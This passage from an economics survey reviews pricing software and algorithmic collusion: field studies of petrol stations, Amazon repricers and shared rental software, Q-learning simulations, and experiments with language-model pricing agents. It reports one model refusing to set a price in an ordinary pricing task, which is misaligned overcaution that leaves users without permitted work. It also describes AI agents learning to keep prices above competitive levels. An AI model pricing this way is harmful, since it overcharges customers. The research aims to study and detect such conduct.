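In the bottom row, seller 2's software copies seller 1's price. Seller 1 knows that it can never be cheaper than seller 2, even for an hour, so it picks the price that is best for both, which is the monopoly price. Here seller 2 could earn more for a while by undercutting, so the rule works only if seller 1 believes that seller 2 will leave its software alone. Brookings' *Are online prices higher because of pricing algorithms?* explains that code gives firms this kind of short-run commitment, which a manager who reconsiders the price every morning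 lacks.

Hourly prices from five large online retailers fit the first part of this account. Brown and MacKay found that the retailers changed prices at regular intervals that differed between firms, and that the faster ones seemed to use rules based on their rivals' prices. Their claim that this raises prices comes from their model. They did not observe the same market with and without the software.

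### When rivals use the same software

Competing firms may also buy their pricing software from one vendor. The vendor could raise all its clients' prices at once, but it also has to sell the software. If it always recommends the monopoly price of 1.925 in the two-seller market and both sellers subscribe, each earns 0.337 before paying the vendor. A seller that stays out while its rival subscribes can charge 1.66 and earn 0.41, so it is better off not subscribing.

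Harrington (2022), in *The Effect of Outsourcing Pricing Algorithms on Market Competition*, models how a profit-seeking vendor would design pricing software. What a firm will pay depends on how much more it earns with the software than without it, and in this model the vendor creates that difference by fitting prices more closely to changes in demand. The software doesn't weaken competition, but customers are worse off and the industry earns more. The effect is larger when products are closer substitutes.

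Pricing software can hurt customers even when the average price stays the same. Suppose a single seller has no costs and sells 6 − *p* units in a slump and 10 − *p* in a boom, with slumps and booms equally likely. Without software it charges 4 all the time and earns 16 on average. With software it charges 3 in slumps and 5 in booms, and earns 17 on average. Customers' average benefit, which is the most they would have been willing to pay minus what they paid, falls from 10 to 8.5 because the price is lower when they buy little and higher when they buy a lot.

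A shared vendor can also combine its clients' data. *Third-Party Pricing Algorithms and Information Sharing*, by Aleksenko and Miklos-Thal, compares software that is allowed to use information about a rival's demand with software that is not. With pooled data, each seller's price responds more to its own demand and to its rival's, so the two prices move together more closely. An investigator could mistake this closer movement for coordination.

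These models assume that each firm decides for itself whether to subscribe. If the firms agree to subscribe and follow the vendor's recommendations, the vendor is running a cartel for them. Harrington finds that such a cartel gains more when the software is better at its legitimate job, so evidence that a product improves pricing does not make collusion less likely. Harrington argues in *The challenges of third-party pricing algorithms for competition law* that a vendor may even have an incentive to recommend high prices without its clients' knowledge.

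Price recommendations can raise or lower prices even when sellers are free to ignore them. *Algorithmic price recommendations and collusion* reports a laboratory experiment in which groups of three sellers received recommendations from one of two algorithms, both designed to support collusion. The sellers took the recommendations into account. The algorithm that recommended only mild punishments lowered prices, while the one whose strategy was stable in theory led to a wider range of outcomes, including more collusive ones.

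### German petrol stations

Pricing software became widely available to German petrol stations in 2017. The stations' prices are public, but information about which stations used the software is not. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) inferred which stations used it from sudden, lasting changes in pricing behaviour that software would be likely to cause. Most of the changes they found came around the time the software spread.

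Comparing stations that adopted the software with those that did not could mislead, because a station might adopt it when its local market is changing anyway. Assad and colleagues therefore used adoption decisions made by each brand's headquarters. When headquarters adopts the software, the brand's stations become more likely to use it, for reasons unrelated to their local competitors.

Adopting pricing software raised fuel stations' margins, but only at stations with local competitors. In an early draft of the study, that increase was 9%. If margins had risen only because the software better estimated what drivers would pay, stations without competitors should have gained too. In markets with two or three stations, margins rose only when all of them had adopted the software. Harrington (2024) quotes this result in discussing a2i Systems, whose software many German stations used.

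Under Brown and MacKay's mechanism, a single fast station should have been enough to raise margins in a two-station market, but in this second result it wasn't. How the programs responded to each other seems to have mattered, but the price data cannot show whether developers designed them to keep prices up or the programs learned to do so by trial and error. The estimates also depend on whether the right stations were identified and whether headquarters changed anything else that affects margins when it introduced the software.

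### Repricing tools on Amazon

Merchants on Amazon often sell exactly the same product, so automatic undercutting should drive prices down. Musolff's *Algorithmic Pricing, Price Wars, and Tacit Collusion* finds that it does at first. Merchants that started using repricing tools cut their own prices by 17%, and market prices fell by about 10%.

The companies that make the tools then added "resetting" strategies, which raise a merchant's price at regular intervals in the hope that competitors will follow. BP did roughly the same on Wednesdays, and resetting produces similar cycles of jumps and gradual cuts. When a merchant adopted resetting in a market with fewer than six serious competitors, both its competitors' prices and the market price eventually rose by 11.4%. A 10% fall followed by an 11.4% rise would leave the price about where it started, but the two estimates describe different changes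 and may not apply to the same products.

Musolff's model projects that prices could rise much further if more merchants adopted these strategies, until the average price over a cycle reached the monopoly price. Cycling was still rare in the data, even though the sample included only products with at least one merchant using a repricing tool.

### Rental software in the United States

The main evidence on competitors that share a pricing software vendor comes from landlords. RealPage, which has faced lawsuits over its software, has more than 80% of the market for software that recommends apartment rents. In *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, Calder-Wang and Kim (2026) collected by hand the dates when management companies adopted such software and combined them with rents and occupancy for individual buildings from 2005 to 2019.

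Managers using the software cut rents faster in downturns and raised them more in recoveries than other managers did. Better forecasting could explain that, so Calder-Wang and Kim estimated how tenants choose between buildings and tested whether each manager maximised its own profit or managers using the same software maximised their joint profit. Joint profit maximisation fitted the data better and implied an average rent increase of $25 a month on 4.2 million units, or about $1.3 billion a year.

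The White House's economists estimated a much larger effect, an extra $70 a month and $3.8 billion for 2023, according to NLIHC's *White House Council of Economic Advisors Releases Analysis of Costs*, a summary by a housing group. This isn't independent evidence, because the Council of Economic Advisers' *Appendix for CEA Issue Brief* (2024) takes its figures for tenants' behaviour from an earlier version of Calder-Wang and Kim's study. A building that raises its rent by 1% loses 4.79% of its demand if it does so alone, but only 1.93% if all buildings do the same, because tenants have nowhere cheaper to go. The council assumed that landlords who share software coordinate their rents, and that their loss falls between these two figures, depending on how many use it. With a quarter of units covered, the loss is about 4.1%, and by the standard formula for a profit-maximising price, rents would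 be about 5% higher than without coordination.

Calder-Wang and Kim tested for coordination, but a test between two models can only show which fits better, and that model may still be wrong. Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues (2026) point out that pooling information can change firms' prices even when each firm pursues only its own profit. Their preliminary paper, *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination*, tries to separate this effect from that of coordination. Froeb, Tschantz and Sokol address the size of the estimate in an article published by PYMNTS. They argue that apartment buildings are usually too full to take in many tenants from a rival that raises its rent, so landlords compete less to begin with and gain little by coordinating.

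### AI pricing across the economy

The studies of petrol, online retail and rents each cover one market. Adams, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *The rise of AI pricing*, used online job advertisements to study many American industries. They counted a firm as adopting AI pricing if it advertised a job that required AI skills and mentioned pricing, and found that larger and more productive firms are more likely to adopt it. The share of pricing jobs that require AI skills has risen more than tenfold since 2010.

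Adopters also grew faster and increased their markups, the gap between price and cost. According to an article from the Kansas City Fed, a one-percentage-point higher AI share of a firm's pricing jobs was associated with extra growth over the period of 0.3% in its markup, just over 1% in its sales and nearly 3% in its employment. The software may not have caused any of this, because firms that were already doing well may have been more likely to hire AI specialists.

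The markups are not evidence of collusion either, because Adams and colleagues can reproduce the pattern with a model of a single firm that has no competitors and uses AI to learn what its customers will pay. To distinguish this explanation from softer competition, they would need to know whether a firm's rivals had also adopted AI, which was the decisive comparison in Germany. Job advertisements are also a poor guide to shared software, because a landlord that subscribes to RealPage does not need to hire an AI specialist.

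## Algorithms that learn to charge high prices

Researchers could not tell from the data on German petrol stations whether developers had designed the pricing software to keep prices up or the software had learned to do so. In a simulation, they can rule out design by writing a learning algorithm with no instructions about rivals. They let it set prices and inspect the strategy it ends up with. Most of this research uses Q-learning, and economists disagree about whether the high prices it produces are collusion or a failure to learn.

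### How Q-learning sets a price

In the usual version of the two-seller market, each seller's algorithm chooses among 15 prices, from 1.43 (just below the competitive price) to 1.97 (just above the monopoly price). It remembers only the two prices charged last period. That pair is the *state*, and there are 15 × 15 = 225 possible states.

For each state, the algorithm keeps a row of 15 numbers, one for each price it could charge next. Each number, or *Q-value*, estimates the total discounted profit from charging that price now and the price with the highest Q-value in every later period. The whole table has 3,375 entries. The algorithm starts with no information about demand and does not model its rival, whose price is just part of the state.

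In most periods, the algorithm charges the price with the highest Q-value in the current row. It then observes its profit π and the new state s′, and updates the one entry it used:

$$Q_{\text{new}}(s,a) = (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\left[\pi + \delta \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\right]$$

Here s is the old state, a is the price charged, and δ is the discount factor. The learning rate α is the weight on new information.

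Suppose both sellers charged 1.78 last period. If they carry on, each earns 0.322 a period, which is worth 6.45 in total at a discount factor of 0.95. But seller 1's table overrates a cut to 1.66, with an entry of 6.50, so seller 1 cuts its price and earns 0.35. Its rival tends to respond to cuts with low prices, so the best entry in the new state's row is only 6.20. With a learning rate of 0.15, the entry for the cut becomes

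$$0.85 \times 6.50 + 0.15 \times (0.35 + 0.95 \times 6.20) = 6.46$$

A second cut with the same result lowers the entry for cutting to 6.43, below the 6.45 for staying at 1.78, so the algorithm stops cutting. The rival's punishment affects the decision only by lowering the value of the state that follows a cut.

An algorithm would learn little about the other prices if it always chose the highest entry, so it sometimes picks a price at random. This exploration becomes less frequent over time. In a typical setting, the chance of a random price in period t is $e^{-0.000004t}$, which is 67% after 100,000 periods, 14% after 500,000 and 2% after a million. On average, random choices alone test each entry about 20 times.

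### The experiment that started the debate

In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) paired two such algorithms and ran 1,000 sessions for each of 10,000 combinations of learning rate and exploration speed. A session ended once both algorithms had kept the same preferred price in every state for 100,000 periods. Sessions usually lasted between 400,000 and several million periods.

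The average profit index was between 0.70 and 0.90 across these combinations. Prices were almost always above the competitive level but rarely as high as the monopoly price. In the setting studied most closely, the average index was 0.85, and both sellers settled on the same constant price in only 28% of sessions. In the rest, their prices differed, moved in cycles, or both.

Prices fell when threats of punishment could not work, as we would expect if such threats had kept prices up. Algorithms with no memory of past prices, which cannot punish, earned only slightly more than the competitive profit. With a discount factor of 0.35, just below the 0.39 needed to sustain the monopoly price with a grim trigger, the profit index was 0.16. Even competitive algorithms could score about 0.12, because the 15 available prices do not include the exact competitive price.

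Calvano and colleagues then tested directly whether the algorithms punished price cuts. After the algorithms had finished learning, they forced one seller to cut its price for a single period and let both algorithms respond. When both had been charging 1.78, the other seller dropped its price to about 1.54 in the next period, whatever the size of the forced cut. Prices usually returned to their old level within five to seven periods. The cut reduced the discounted profit of the seller that made it by 3% to 4% on average and was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases.

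After a small forced price cut, both sellers charged even less in the next period before prices recovered. Calvano and colleagues point out that this would be hard to explain if prices were simply returning to a stable level. The grim trigger never appeared. With so much random exploration, one seller would soon have cut its price by accident and started a price war that neither algorithm could easily leave.

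Adding sellers weakened collusion less than theory and experiments with people suggest. The profit index was 0.64 with three sellers and 0.56 with four. In Fonseca and Normann's experiment, groups of four people who could not talk set prices close to cost, though in a market with identical goods. Lowering one seller's unit cost from 1.00 to 0.25 reduced the index only to 0.71. Collusion weakened most when a seller entered and left the market at random. The index then fell below 0.60, and punishments became so mild that a sizeable share of price cuts were profitable.

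### Punishment or failed learning

High prices can also persist because an algorithm never learns that it would earn more by undercutting its rival. *Algorithmic collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2023) calls this *spurious* collusion, and calls collusion *genuine* when the rival's response makes undercutting unprofitable. A competition authority would need to treat the two differently, because a better algorithm would be enough to end spurious collusion.

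Asker, Fershtman and Pakes (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithm Design, and Pricing*, showed that the prices algorithms reach depend heavily on what they learn from each period. Ordinary Q-learning is *asynchronous*, meaning that it updates only the entry for the price it charged. A *synchronous* algorithm also calculates what it would have earned at every other price and updates those entries too. Synchronous algorithms priced competitively, but asynchronous algorithms that maximized only current profit reached prices close to the monopoly level, even though the threat of future punishment cannot influence such algorithms.

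Calvano and colleagues attribute this result to the way those algorithms explored. Asker and colleagues had set all the initial Q-values too high, so each price earned less than the algorithm had estimated, and the algorithm moved on to another. This makes an algorithm test every price without any random choices, but the testing stops once the estimates are no longer too high. A low price that sold nothing because the rival charged even less can then keep a low Q-value long after the rival has raised its price.

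To test this explanation, Calvano and colleagues had two algorithms sell identical goods to buyers who would pay up to 2. Each unit cost the seller 1. Algorithms without memory that explored at random nearly always settled on 1.07, the lowest available price above cost. When they started from inflated estimates instead, their prices stayed well above cost. Patient algorithms with memory and random exploration earned more than 80% of the monopoly profit, and when one was forced to cut its price, the other punished it.

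Two algorithms can also come to charge high prices together because they learn from the same events. Martino Banchio and Giacomo Mantegazza studied this in a prisoner's dilemma played by algorithms without memory. Suppose two sellers can charge only 1.473 or 1.925 and care only about current profit. Both estimate that the low price earns 0.30 and the high price 0.28, so both charge the low price, and each earns 0.223. With a learning rate of 0.15, their estimate for the low price falls to 0.288 and then to 0.279, while their estimate for the high price stays at 0.28 because neither is charging it. Both therefore switch to the high price in the same period, and each earns 0.337. If they later return to the low price while experimenting, their estimate for it falls again, and they can switch back to the high price together.

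Banchio and Mantegazza call this *spontaneous coupling*. It disappears if the algorithms explore enough, or if they update both estimates at once. A seller that calculated what the high price would have earned against a low-priced rival would see that it was only 0.118 and keep its price low.

In the extreme case, two identical algorithms that make no random choices always charge the same price, so neither finds out what it would earn by undercutting the other. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) describes a study in which deterministic algorithms always learned to cooperate in a repeated prisoner's dilemma and randomised ones never did.

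Ibrahim Abada and Xavier Lambin found seemingly collusive behaviour among algorithms that bought and sold stored electricity, and traced it to imperfect exploration. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) proves a related result for any number of firms using Q-learning with limited experimentation. It gives conditions under which prices stay fixed above the competitive level once experimentation ends, and a minimum probability that this happens. The firms keep charging the high price because they never learned what they would earn by undercutting it.

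More exploration does not always reduce collusion. In the 2020 experiment, profits tended to be highest when the algorithms explored extensively and learned slowly, but *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025) reports that Q-learning with enough random exploration shows no collusion. The difference probably depends on whether exploration ends. If a rival keeps setting random prices forever, its next price depends less on what a seller does today, so a punishment strategy is less effective. If exploration is long but fades, the algorithms have time to learn about punishments and can then use them reliably.

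### What the forced price cut can prove

den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel (2022), in *Artificial Collusion*, argue that the forced-cut test cannot establish collusion. They simplified the market to two prices, the competitive 1.473 and the monopoly 1.925, so that they could classify every strategy. Only two strategies that punish a cut can form an equilibrium when both sellers use them. One is the grim trigger. The other, *win-stay, lose-shift*, charges the high price if both sellers charged the same price last period, and the low price otherwise.

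In the 1,000 simulations, 41% of pairs ended with both sellers using win-stay, lose-shift, and about 2% with both using the grim trigger. In roughly 4%, both sellers always charged the low price. The remaining 53% were not in equilibrium, so at least one seller could have done better with another strategy. Yet both sellers charged the high price about 75% of the time, more often than equilibrium punishment strategies could explain.

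den Boer and colleagues also constructed a pair of strategies that passes the test without being collusive. Seller 2 responds to a cut by seller 1 with one period at the low price, and seller 1 charges the low price in that period too. Both then return to the high price. If a researcher forces seller 1 to cut, this looks like punishment followed by forgiveness. But seller 1 never responds to cuts by seller 2, so seller 2 could undercut it every period for free.

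The pattern alone is therefore not enough, but Calvano and colleagues had other evidence. They calculated each algorithm's best possible response to its rival's final strategy. In about half of the sessions in their main setting, both algorithms were already using that response along the path they followed, and the average profit index in those sessions was 0.85. At prices that high, a seller can nearly always gain immediately by undercutting. If undercutting was still not its best choice, the seller must have stood to lose more profit later than it gained at first. That later loss counts as enforcement under the narrow definition of collusion, whatever form the punishment took. In the other sessions, the algorithms were usually close to their best response, but the case for genuine collusion is weaker. Across all sessions, the average loss from not using the best response was 0.2% of profit.

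Epivent and Lambin found that the algorithms punish a rival for raising its price as well as for cutting it, which a strategist would be unlikely to choose to do. Calvano and colleagues accept that this is puzzling, but note that the grim trigger would also respond to any departure from the agreed price.

### Whether firms would use such algorithms

Even genuine collusion would matter little if algorithms took too long to learn it. In the middle of the range of settings that Calvano and colleagues tested, the algorithms took 850,000 periods on average to learn, or about 19 months if sellers changed prices every minute. Den Boer and colleagues calculate that, with a discount factor of 0.95, everything a seller earns after period 165 adds less than 0.1% to its total discounted profit. In those first 165 periods, the algorithms set nearly all their prices at random.

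Random pricing was profitable in this experiment because most of the 15 available prices were above the competitive one. Two sellers who choose among them at random earn a profit of 0.280 each, compared with 0.223 at the competitive price. If the prices had been spread evenly on both sides of the competitive price, the sellers would have earned only 0.172 each. A firm that started using the algorithm in a real market could therefore lose money for a long time before the algorithm learned to collude.

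Firms could train their algorithms in a simulation before using them in the market. Calvano and colleagues tested how much of that training would carry over by pairing trained algorithms with new partners. The profit index fell from 0.85 to about 0.20, so most of the coordination was specific to the original pair. The index then recovered in less than a tenth of the original training time. Den Boer and colleagues object that a firm cannot train this way without already knowing how its customers respond to prices, which is much of what a pricing algorithm has to learn.

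A firm's rival might also choose a different algorithm. Den Boer and colleagues tested Exp3, a standard algorithm that ignores the rival's past prices and picks a price more often the more profit that price has earned. The table gives the profit index for a discount factor of 0.9999, which corresponds to daily price changes and an interest rate of 3.7% a year. Here the index uses discounted profit and includes the training period.

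| Seller's own algorithm | Rival uses Q-learning | Rival uses Exp3 |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | 0.49 | 0.26 |
| Exp3 | 0.62 | 0.37 |

The choice of algorithm is a prisoner's dilemma, because a seller earns more with Exp3 whichever algorithm its rival uses, yet both sellers are better off if both use Q-learning. In the journal version of *Artificial Collusion*, den Boer and colleagues argue that sellers would probably need an explicit cartel agreement to synchronise as closely as those in the experiment, which start the same algorithm at the same moment with the same settings.

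There is also little evidence that firms use Q-learning to set prices, as *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* points out. Deep reinforcement learning, which replaces Q-learning's table with a neural network, can learn about many similar states at once. Results so far are mixed. Kevin Frick used *actor-critic* algorithms, which learn a pricing rule and an estimate of its value at the same time. According to Calvano and colleagues, these learned genuine collusion much faster than Q-learning. But Deng, Schiffer and Bichler found in 2024 that table-based algorithms colluded more than neural networks, and that proximal policy optimisation, a widely used deep learning method, was less prone to collusion than the others. Abada, Lambin and Nikolay Tchakarov also found that more sophisticated algorithms moved towards competitive prices. In 2026, Tran and Yu trained small language models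 by reinforcement learning against copies of themselves, and the models settled on a fixed markup close to the competitive one.

Faster learning therefore removes one obstacle to collusion, but it also makes an algorithm more likely to learn that undercutting is profitable. Which effect is stronger seems to depend on the algorithm and the market.

### High prices without threats

Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues showed in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (2024) that high prices need neither a threat nor a mistake, contrary to the assumption behind the dispute so far. In their model, one seller uses a *no-regret* algorithm, such as Exp3, which over time earns at least about as much as the best single price would have earned against the rival's actual prices. The other seller then chooses the pricing policy that earns it the most against that algorithm.

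Suppose two sellers offer identical goods that cost 1.00 to supply, and buyers will pay up to 2.00. Seller 1 uses the no-regret algorithm. Seller 2 draws a new price at random every period, without looking at what seller 1 has done. It charges 2.00 with a probability of 37% and otherwise something between 1.37 and 2.00, so that the chance of its price being above any lower price *p* in that range is

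$$\frac{0.37}{p-1}$$

For any price *p* in the range, seller 1 earns a margin of *p* − 1 whenever seller 2 is more expensive, which averages 0.37 regardless of *p*. A tiny adjustment to seller 2's probabilities therefore makes a price just under 2.00 the best choice, and seller 1 learns to charge it. Seller 2 then makes the sale whenever it draws a lower price, and also earns about 0.37 on average. Buyers pay 1.74 on average, although the competitive price is 1.00. The builders' ring in Kumatori could have used the same calculation to stop its losers from undercutting the winner.

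Seller 2 cannot threaten seller 1, because its prices do not depend on seller 1's. Seller 1's algorithm includes no strategy for punishment either. Seller 2 could win every sale for a while by always charging slightly less than seller 1, but seller 1's algorithm would gradually learn to undercut that price, as any competent learner would. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues prove that high prices arise with any no-regret algorithm, provided seller 2 does at least as well as it would by pricing at random. They conclude that the definition of algorithmic collusion may need to include strategies without threats. If the definition stays narrow, preventing collusion would not prevent all the harm.

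### Bidding algorithms

Advertisers use software to bid in millions of online auctions, so learning algorithms get far more practice there than they could in most shops. Banchio and Andrzej Skrzypacz tested Q-learning in repeated auctions in *Artificial Intelligence and Auction Design* (2022). The algorithms learned to bid well below what the item was worth to them in first-price auctions, where the winner pays its own bid, but not in second-price auctions.

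Algorithms learn to keep bids low more easily in first-price auctions than in second-price auctions. The reverse is true of human bidding rings, whose members are more tempted to cheat in a first-price auction. The difference comes from how the algorithms recover after experimenting. If one algorithm bids 0.20 in a first-price auction, the other does best by bidding just above it, say 0.25, because bidding more wastes money. The two bids therefore stay close, which makes it easier for the algorithms to return to low bids together. In a second-price auction, a higher bid does not raise the price the winner pays, so an algorithm has no reason to stay just above its rival.

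Banchio and Skrzypacz also found that bidding became more competitive when the auctioneer told bidders the lowest bid that would have won. Google introduced this kind of feedback when it switched to first-price auctions. The feedback lets an algorithm work out what its other bids would have earned, as synchronous learning does in a pricing game. But publishing bids can help a ring of people punish its members, so the same disclosure could make collusion harder for algorithms and easier for people.

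### Trading algorithms

Two traders who know what an asset is worth collude by each ordering 0.53 units, instead of the competitive 0.71, for every 1.00 by which its value exceeds the current price. If the gap is 1.00, each earns 0.265 on average, but one of them could earn 0.298 at the other's expense by buying 0.80 units. The market maker who sets the price sees only the total of all orders, including those from uninformed investors. Because the colluding traders order less, other investors trade at prices further from the asset's true value.

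Winston Dou, Itay Goldstein and Yan Ji put Q-learning algorithms in this kind of market in *AI-Powered Trading, Algorithmic Collusion, and Price Efficiency* (2025). The algorithms earned more than the competitive profit in two ways. One arose when uninformed investors traded little, which made the price informative enough for the algorithms to learn a trigger strategy like the one in Green and Porter's model. Under this strategy, the algorithms responded to unusual price movements with a period of aggressive trading.

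When uninformed trading was heavy, the algorithms kept their orders small because of a learning bias. If uninformed investors happen to push the price up by 0.50, a trader loses 0.40 on an order of 0.80 units but only 0.25 on an order of 0.50, so bad luck lowers the estimated profit from large orders more. An algorithm that has had bad luck with large orders stops placing them, and so never corrects its estimate. After good luck, it keeps placing the order until its estimate comes back down, so the error doesn't last.

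In a 2026 audit, Tran and Yu found that Q-learners punish deviations in pricing but not in ordinary trading. The researchers could remove the bias by letting the algorithms learn from orders they had not placed.

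## Pricing agents built on language models

A firm that sets prices with Q-learning must either let the algorithm experiment on real customers or build an accurate simulation of them. A large language model needs neither, because its developer has already trained it on a vast amount of text. A merchant can describe the business in a few sentences and ask for a price. Fish and colleagues note that Delta, Virgin Atlantic and Alibaba's second-hand marketplace Xianyu already use pricing tools built on generative AI. An *LLM agent* is a program in which a language model makes decisions, in this case pricing decisions. Researchers have tested LLM agents in markets where the agents can only set prices and in markets where they can also write to each other.

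### Two language models in the two-seller market

Fish and colleagues had two copies of OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) compete in the two-seller market for 300 periods. In each period, each agent received its unit cost, the price above which no customer would buy, both sellers' prices for the last 100 periods, and its own sales and profits. It did not receive the demand formula or any indication that its rival was a program. Because the model keeps no memory between periods, each agent wrote two notes, one with plans and one with insights, to read in the next period.

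Of five models, only GPT-4 found the monopoly price when it was the only seller in a market. Claude 2.1 refused to set a price in two of its three runs and abandoned them. GPT-4 found the monopoly price in all 12 runs with notes, but in only 6 of 12 without them.

The experiment compared two prompts. Both told the agent to make long-run profit its top priority and to explore many strategies. The first added that "you should not take actions which undermine profitability". The second encouraged risky or aggressive experiments and added that "pricing lower than your competitor will typically lead to more product sold". Neither mentioned collusion, retaliation or price wars.

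Each text was used in 21 runs, and the results cover the last 50 periods of each run. Under the second text, the average price was 1.689, between the competitive price of 1.473 and the monopoly price of 1.925, and the profit index was 0.55. Under the first text, prices were much higher and sometimes exceeded the monopoly price, and profits came close to the monopoly level. The agents reached these prices within 300 periods, while Q-learners need hundreds of thousands.

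When asked whether a price below the rival's would sell more, agents with either text answered yes in all 20 trials, so the second text did not work by teaching them something new about demand. A cautious merchant would not learn much by asking the model about collusion, because GPT-4 replied that it would not help a merchant collude with other sellers.

Prices stayed high despite random changes in demand and a quality advantage for one seller. In February 2026 the researchers repeated the first text with GPT-5.2, a model two years newer. The average price was 1.79, but the profit index was only 0.43. If both sellers had charged 1.79 throughout, the index would have been 0.89, so in some runs the two prices must have been far apart or well above the monopoly price. GPT-5.2 therefore overcharged customers but did not coordinate as profitably as GPT-4 had.

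The prompt's wording also mattered in auctions. Two agents bid repeatedly in a first-price auction for an item worth the same to both, so competition should push their bids up to its full value. Agents earned 0.6% of the item's value per auction when reminded that higher bids win more often, and 11.5% when reminded that lower bids cost less. Each could have earned close to 50% if they had shared the wins at a price near zero.

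### Fear of a price war

The agents' written plans give some indication of why they kept prices high. Fish and colleagues split the plans into 88,419 sentences and found 239 that mentioned a price war. By an automatic measure of meaning, 221 of these were about avoiding one, and 60% of those 221 came from agents given the first text. Those agents also wrote more about keeping prices in a profitable range, while agents given the second text wrote more about undercutting and exploring.

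A model's stated reasons may not drive its choices, so the researchers tested their effect with a method called *implantation*. They rewound a finished run to an early point, between periods 2 and 13, and replaced one agent's plans with a sentence such as a warning to avoid large price cuts that could start a price war. They also erased the agent's insights so that these could not contradict the new plan. They then let the agent set its next price and compared that with the price in the original run. Across 3,024 cases, the warning raised the price by an average of 0.039.

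In another 4,032 cases, the researchers erased the insights in the same way and implanted a plan to undercut the rival, and the price fell by 0.038. The difference between the two sets of cases was 0.077, about a sixth of the distance from the competitive to the monopoly price. Erasing the insights cannot explain this difference, even if it affected the price, because the researchers did it in both sets.

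The price-war warning had a smaller effect on agents with the first text (0.020) than on those with the second (0.058), which suggests that the first text already steered agents away from price wars. The experiment measured only the next price in the early periods, so it does not establish how much of the high price 250 periods later comes from avoiding price wars.

Whether the fear was justified is a separate matter. Using periods 101 to 300, the researchers estimated how an agent's price depends on both sellers' previous prices:

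$$p_t = \text{constant} + \gamma \times \text{own price}_{t-1} + \lambda \times \text{rival's price}_{t-1}$$

| | First text | Second text |
|---|---|---|
| Weight on own last price (γ) | 0.484 | 0.280 |
| Weight on rival's last price (λ) | 0.103 | 0.022 |

Under the first text, if a rival cuts its price by 0.10, the agent cuts its own by about 0.01 in the next period. If the rival's price stays lower, the agent's cut grows to 0.02, or 20% of the rival's cut, because the agent's price also depends on its own previous price (0.103/(1 − 0.484) = 0.20). Fish and colleagues read this as consistent with a scheme of rewards and punishments that is steeper under the text that produced higher prices.

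But the response is weak. A seller interested only in this period's profit would respond to the same cut by lowering its price by about 0.04. Suppose both sellers charge 1.925 and one permanently drops to 1.66. At the estimated rates, the other would eventually come down to about 1.87, and the seller that cut its price would earn 0.39 a period instead of 0.34, so the response would not deter the cut. However, the estimate averages over ordinary price changes, and the agents might react more sharply to a large cut. Testing this requires forcing a price cut, as Calvano and colleagues did with Q-learners.

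On this evidence, the agents meet the broad definition of algorithmic collusion, but it is unclear whether they meet the narrow one, which requires enforcement. An agent that predicts a price war if it undercuts its rival will keep its price high even if the rival would never start one. Two copies of the same model with the same instructions are likely to make the same prediction, so a shared bias can keep both prices high without enforcement. The sellers then resemble Q-learners that never learned what undercutting would earn them.

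Rivals could easily end up with the same prompt. Fish and colleagues point to OpenAI's GPT Store, where users share ready-made prompts, including some for pricing. When the researchers gave one seller the first prompt and the other the second, both prices still stayed above the competitive level. The seller with the second prompt charged less and earned more than its rival, and the rival charged less than it would have against a seller with the same prompt as its own.

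### Unequal agents and extra sellers

Real competitors will often differ in more than their instructions. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, tested such differences one at a time with agents based on DeepSeek-R1, a model whose weights are public. They varied an agent's patience by telling it the period over which to maximise profit, and its access to data by giving it more or less of its rival's price history.

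| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two impatient agents | about 0% |
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient, one impatient | 10% |
| One with more data, one with less | 7% |
| One large model, one smaller model | 21% |
| One patient agent, one Q-learner that has stopped learning | 2% |
| One patient agent, one Q-learner that keeps learning | 8% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
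| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

In the standard two-seller market, a 22% lift would mean a price of about 1.80.

The first three rows only partly fit the incentive condition. An impatient seller should undercut any price above the competitive one, whatever punishment follows, so one such seller should end collusion. Yet a 10% lift remained. Brown and MacKay's work on fast and slow repricing suggests a possible reason. In the standard market, a patient seller whose rival always picks the most profitable reply charges 1.64, which is 11% above the competitive level, and the rival charges 1.55, which is 5% above it. Neither seller threatens the other. Keppo and colleagues used their own market, so the figures need not match, but part of the remaining lift may not be collusion.

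Fish and colleagues also tried to make their agents less patient by changing the second text to say that profit received sooner is always preferable to profit received later. The average price barely changed, from 1.689 to 1.685. This may be because the new wording also describes a patient seller. A seller with a discount factor of 0.99 prefers earlier profit too, and in this market any discount factor above 0.39 is enough to sustain the monopoly price. The new wording may even have had the opposite of the intended effect, because the notes it produced were 1.7 times as likely to discuss price wars. Keppo and colleagues instead changed the horizon itself.

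Unequal data weakens collusion because, as Stigler argued, a seller that cannot follow its rival's prices cannot tell when to punish it. In the experiment, unequal data weakened collusion between two language models more than any other difference between them.

When a 32-billion-parameter model competed against a 14-billion-parameter one, prices took longer to settle but ended up nearly as high as between models of equal size. The larger model set the price and the smaller one followed, much as Perth's petrol retailers followed BP. Regulators who hope that a variety of AI products will keep prices down therefore need to consider how those products differ.

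Keppo and colleagues attribute the low prices against Q-learners to incompatible ways of signalling. They argue that coordination fails because a Q-learner cannot recognise a language model's attempts to cooperate. But trained Q-learners also coordinate badly with unfamiliar Q-learners, and a run of 1,000 periods gives them little time to adapt. The low prices may therefore be due more to the partners being new to each other than to their being different types of algorithm. The result is still consistent with evidence from German petrol stations, whose margins rose in small markets only once every station had adopted pricing software.

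Adding a third seller raised the lift to 36%, but this may not reflect stronger collusion. Under the same type of demand, a market with three sellers has a competitive price of about 1.37 and a monopoly price of about 2.00, so a perfect cartel of three could charge 46% more than the competitive price, compared with 31% for a cartel of two. Two and three agents achieved about the same share of the possible increase. Three silent agents still colluded much more successfully than the people in Huck, Normann and Oechssler's experiment, who produced roughly the competitive quantity in groups of three. With five agents, this advantage nearly disappeared.

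### Sellers that can send messages

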